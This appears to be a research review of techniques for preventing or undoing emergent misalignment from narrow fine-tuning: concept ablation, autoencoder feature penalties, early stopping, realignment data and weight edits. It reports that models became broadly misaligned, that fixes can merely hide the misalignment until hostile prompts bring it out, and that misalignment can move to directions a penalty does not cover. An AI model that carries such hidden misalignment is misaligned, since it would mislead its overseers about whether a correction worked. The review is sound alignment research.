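Concept ablation fine-tuning is a way to prevent a fault rather than repair it. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025), Casademunt, Juang and colleagues first fine-tune a model normally. They then look for directions that represent unwanted concepts, either among the main directions in which fine-tuning shifted the activations or among the features of a sparse autoencoder. Next, they go back to the original model and repeat the fine-tuning, removing those directions from the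 activations throughout. They run the resulting model with nothing removed.

Removing a direction from a model's activations during training changes what the model can learn. Suppose the unit vector v represents the unwanted concept and h is the activation before removal. Later layers then receive h − (h·v)v. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to this altered activation, the gradient passed back to earlier layers is g − (g·v)v. For example, if g is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the earlier layers get (0, 4). A change that only moves h along v can no longer lower the loss, so the gradient does not push the model towards it.

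Casademunt and colleagues tested the method on insecure code. They removed directions that were active on text about subjects such as violence, illegal activities and secrets. With directions taken from the activation shift, misalignment fell 18-fold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B, and both models still learned to write insecure code. Models trained on fewer insecure examples were much more misaligned at the same level of insecure coding, so the method did not work simply by making the models learn less. Directions a person chose by reading example texts also worked better than random directions or the largest ones.

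The method requires no examples of the harmful answers a developer wants to prevent, but someone has to recognise the unwanted concepts among the directions. Casademunt and colleagues already knew that insecure code can cause misalignment, so violence was an obvious concept to remove. A developer who didn't know what might go wrong would find it harder to choose which concepts to remove. Reusing directions from another fine-tune is risky, since Li and colleagues found that misalignment directions do not always transfer between datasets. The concepts also have to be separable. The method failed on one multiple-choice task because the researchers couldn't find separate features for two related points of grammar.

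It is less clear why the method works. Setting the component along v to zero can move an activation towards misalignment. For example, if the component is normally −3 and positive values produce misalignment, setting it to zero shifts the activation towards misalignment by 3. The model then has less need to learn misalignment during training, and the shift disappears when the component is no longer set to zero.

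Casademunt and colleagues tried to separate this effect from that of blocking the gradient, and report the results in the discussion below their post. In one model, changing the activations while letting the gradient through worked almost as well as the full method. In the other, it did not reduce misalignment at all, but blocking only the gradient recovered most of the benefit. The procedure therefore seems to work for different reasons in the two models, which makes it hard to predict whether it would work in a third. Steering in the wrong direction may even do harm. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a model away from misalignment during training raised misalignment from 24 to 51 per cent.

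It also matters whether the constraint applies to activations or weights. In Nadaf's experiment, removing directions from the activations during fine-tuning eliminated misalignment. Preventing the matrices that write to the residual stream from changing along the same directions left the misalignment rate almost unchanged, at 26.6 per cent compared with 26.7 per cent without the constraint. One likely reason is that earlier layers can change a matrix's input, which can increase its output along a direction even if the matrix itself stays the same.

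### Blocking some routes and leaving others

Casademunt and colleagues warn that a model may learn to work around the directions they remove. This could explain why concept ablation only modestly weakened the readable traces that Minder and colleagues studied. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) give a clearer example of this in *BLOCK-EM*, where they penalised a small set of autoencoder features during fine-tuning instead of removing directions.

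Researchers chose 20 features at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B. Steering with each feature could make the original model misaligned and make a misaligned version less misaligned. During fine-tuning, they added a penalty whenever one of these features moved further in the misaligned direction than in the original model, and the penalty grew with the square of the difference. They did not constrain the other features.

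Preventing misalignment doesn't always require giving up the narrow behaviour a model is trained on. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found the features in a model trained on bad financial advice, then used them in a penalty during six fine-tunes on different subjects, including vulnerable code. At one penalty strength, misalignment fell by an average of 93 per cent, while the share of incoherent answers rose by only 2.7 percentage points. The models still gave the bad advice or code they had been trained to give almost as often as before. In Nadaf's experiment, by contrast, removing directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice.

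These figures come from a single pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Freezing every layer after layer 20 did not prevent this. Copying the original model's layer 20 activations into the misaligned model as it generated each token eliminated the misalignment, so the cause was at or before layer 20. A new search at that layer found other features that could control misalignment, which suggests that training had shifted the behaviour to directions the penalty didn't cover.

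### Stopping before misalignment appears

If misalignment comes with longer training, stopping sooner might avoid it without the need to find a direction. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested this on 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and repeated this with a second random seed for all but one model. They gave each copy 240 unfinished sentences, such as "When my existence is threatened, I would", and had it complete each one three times. A language model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as misaligned if the insecure-code copy scored significantly lower than the secure-code copy.

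After training on insecure code, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were misaligned with both seeds, and three other models were misaligned with one. But when Schreiber and Goldstein trained the models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned.

The researchers saved each model about eight times during roughly 40 training steps, then looked for the latest version that was not significantly misaligned. Across the seven misaligned runs on insecure code, that version had learned an average of 93 per cent of the coding task. It had learned at least 90 per cent in five of the runs, and 75 and 87 per cent in the other two. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the task by step 8, before its alignment fell sharply.

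Some of these versions may have passed by chance, because a real difference can fail to reach statistical significance. Choosing the latest passing version out of eight makes a chance pass more likely. Testing the chosen versions on new sentences would show how many were really aligned.

Early stopping did not work for medical advice. The last safe versions had achieved, on average, only 39 per cent of the full reduction in training loss, and none had achieved 90 per cent. Many of the test sentences concern harm and human safety, so a model can hardly learn to give reckless medical advice without scoring worse on them. Early stopping seems to help when the unwanted behaviour is further from what the developer is trying to teach.

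The success of early stopping also depends on which behaviour the developer monitors. In 13 runs, models trained on insecure code became less accurate on TruthfulQA, a test based on common misconceptions. Stopping early avoided this in 11 of them, but in the other two the last safe version had learned 6 per cent of the task or less. Of the 15 runs that showed misalignment or reduced accuracy, only five showed both, so a version that looks safe on one measure may fail on the other.

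OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not give access to intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein trained it at 3 per cent of the default learning rate instead. The model kept 98 per cent of its performance on the coding task, and the alignment gap between the insecure-code and secure-code copies shrank by about three quarters.

Stopping training early may sometimes only hide misalignment. Under three hostile system prompts, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B gave misaligned completions 43 to 48 per cent of the time, close to the fully trained version (52 to 53 per cent) and well above the version trained on secure code (21 to 27 per cent). The result for DeepSeek-V3.1 was more encouraging. When told to be evil, its early-stopped version gave misaligned completions 45 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the secure-code version and 74 per cent for the fully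 trained one. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that early stopping prevented misalignment from forming in DeepSeek but only suppressed it in Qwen. If so, a little further training might bring it out in Qwen, though they did not test this.

### Realignment with a few good examples

Developers can try to repair a misaligned model by training it on good examples. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues found that this repair can look much faster and more lasting than it is.

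Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. At intervals, they asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each and counted the misaligned answers. The rate rose during the first phase, fell after about 40 safe examples in the second, and stayed low in the third. A few safe examples seemed to have corrected the model and made it resistant to further bad advice.

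However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the model could become misaligned again. They conclude that the length difference also largely explained why the repair had looked immediate. They saw similar trends with medical advice.

They don't establish why length mattered. The model may have quickly learned to write longer answers, which leave more room for the warnings and qualifications that a judge rates as safe. This would help explain the fast repair, but not why the second round of risky advice had so little effect. One could test this explanation by training a misaligned model on long answers about unrelated subjects.

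The experiment used one model and mostly one dataset, so answer length may matter less elsewhere. A repaired model that can become misaligned again isn't necessarily worse than the original, which was vulnerable too. If the second misalignment took fewer examples than the first, the repair would have left some effect of the first in place. Comparing the two numbers of examples, with answer lengths matched, would test the repair's durability better than checking whether the model can become misaligned again.

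Rao and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the LoRA weights. The weights changed direction sharply at around step 200 of the first phase, as earlier work had reported. But this change did not coincide with the change in behaviour or recur in later phases, so it would not have helped a developer decide when to stop training.

### A brevity edit followed by ordinary training

A developer might instead build a steering direction into the weights, release the model, and leave customers to fine-tune it further. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) tested whether such edits last through this fine-tuning, using five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their main example of strengthening a behaviour was brevity.

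They found a direction d for brevity by comparing average activations on requests with and without an instruction to be brief. They then replaced matrices W that write to the residual stream with

W + a ddᵀW,

where a sets the strength and varies between layers. If a matrix's output had a component of 2 along d and a is 0.5, the component becomes 3, and everything perpendicular to d stays the same. The edit can therefore strengthen a signal for brevity but can't create one. An automatic search chose the strengths, balancing shorter answers against changes in how the model responded to ordinary requests.

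Glass and colleagues then trained all the weights in two separate ways. For supervised fine-tuning, they used 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a general collection of instructions and answers. For reinforcement learning, they used a collection of prompts from Anthropic and a second model that scored the answers. The table gives the average length, in tokens, of answers to 300 questions that each included an instruction to be brief.

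| Model | Original | Edited | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |
| Average | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

The averages suggest that answers mostly stayed short after supervised fine-tuning, but its effect varied greatly between models. Answers from the three Llama models stayed short or became shorter. SOLAR's returned to their original length, and Qwen's regained about 70 per cent of the length they had lost, although that was only ten tokens.

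Training could also change the length of answers by itself. To check this, Glass and colleagues gave the unedited models the same reinforcement learning. Those models' answers averaged 95.9 tokens, compared with 59.4 for the edited models, so the edit was still having an effect. Glass and colleagues don't report the same control for supervised fine-tuning. If training on OpenOrca alone would have cut Llama-3.1-8B's answers to 70 tokens, the edit to that model could have lost all its effect and still appear intact. Similarly, SOLAR's answers could have become longer because of training on OpenOrca, whether or not the model had been edited.

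### How behaviour returns while the edit remains

Glass and colleagues also measured how much of the edit itself the training had undone. If E is the change that the edit made to the weights, and U is the change that later training made, the fraction reversed is

−(U·E)/‖E‖²,

where U·E multiplies matching entries and adds the results. For example, if E is (10, 0) and U is (−0.05, 3), the fraction is 0.5/100, or 0.5 per cent, although training moved the weights by 3 in another direction. Across all 20 runs, training reversed at most 0.79 per cent of the edit. SOLAR's brevity therefore disappeared while more than 99 per cent of the edit was still in its weights.

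This is less surprising given how little the training changed the weights. Supervised fine-tuning of the brevity models changed the weights along d by an average of only 1.35 per cent of their original size in that direction. If an edit had strengthened that direction by 50 per cent, a change of this size could have reversed at most 2.7 per cent of the edit, even if it pointed in exactly the opposite direction. The low figures show that behaviour can return without much of the edit being undone, but they don't show that training avoided the edit.

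Training can do so in several ways. Suppose the brevity of an answer depends on c × r, where c is the component along d and r is how strongly a later layer responds to it. In the original model, c is 2 and r is 1. The edit raises c to 3, so the product rises from 2 to 3. If training then lowers r to 2/3, the product returns to 2, although the edited matrices are unchanged. Training could also change the inputs to the edited matrices, or strengthen another direction that favours long answers. Glass and colleagues did not trace which of these happened.

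Glass and colleagues attribute the loss of behaviour to how strongly the training counteracts it. A second edit, which weakened refusals, lost most of its effect in supervised fine-tuning but very little in reinforcement learning. About one in a thousand OpenOrca examples contained a refusal, while few discouraged brevity. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for SOLAR, which lost its brevity after training on the same data as the Llama models. Glass and colleagues also did not vary the share of opposing examples.

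Their results also don't show that reinforcement learning disrupts edits less than the other method. The reinforcement learning runs used different data, fewer than half as many training steps and a learning rate ten times smaller, so the paper rightly doesn't compare the two methods.

### What further training can use again

Experiments with edited facts give more direct evidence that a correction can fail while the edited weights stay the same. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited facts in several models and then fine-tuned the models on unrelated questions. More edits failed when they trained only the unedited layers than when they trained every layer. In the first case, the edited weights could not change, so changes in the other layers must have altered how the model produced or used the edited information.

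How well the edits survived further training depended on the model and the training method. Cheng and colleagues used MEMIT to make 100 edits in each of two models, GPT-J and Llama 2. Full fine-tuning lowered the edits' success rate from 99 to 98 per cent in GPT-J, but from 86 to 23 per cent in Llama 2. LoRA lowered it more than full fine-tuning did in GPT-J, to 89 per cent, but much less in Llama 2, to 76 per cent.

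A compact edit can also block a direction but leave in place the layers that respond to it. Nadaf edited the matrices that write to the residual stream to clear the misalignment directions from them, then added those directions back to the activations in increasing amounts. The edited model began to favour misaligned answers at the same amount as the unedited one. Anything that restored the signal, including further training, could therefore restore the behaviour. This test is useful because it can expose a fragile correction without retraining the model. But Nadaf's edit was also a poor one, and a better edit might have done more. When Nadaf extracted the misalignment directions again from the edited model, about 97 per cent of what emerged lay in the space that the edit should have cleared.

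A wider correction might last longer, because it would leave fewer other ways for training to bring the same behaviour back. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiment comes closest to testing this. When they penalised both the original 20 features and the ones that had taken over, misalignment stayed lower throughout the longer training. However, their penalty was active during that training, whereas an edit has to last without one. A fairer test would correct the same fault in two models, using a compact edit in one and a wide edit in the other, then give both the same further training. Until that is done, developers should test a corrected model's behaviour after every later fine-tune, because an edit can remain in the weights and no longer work.
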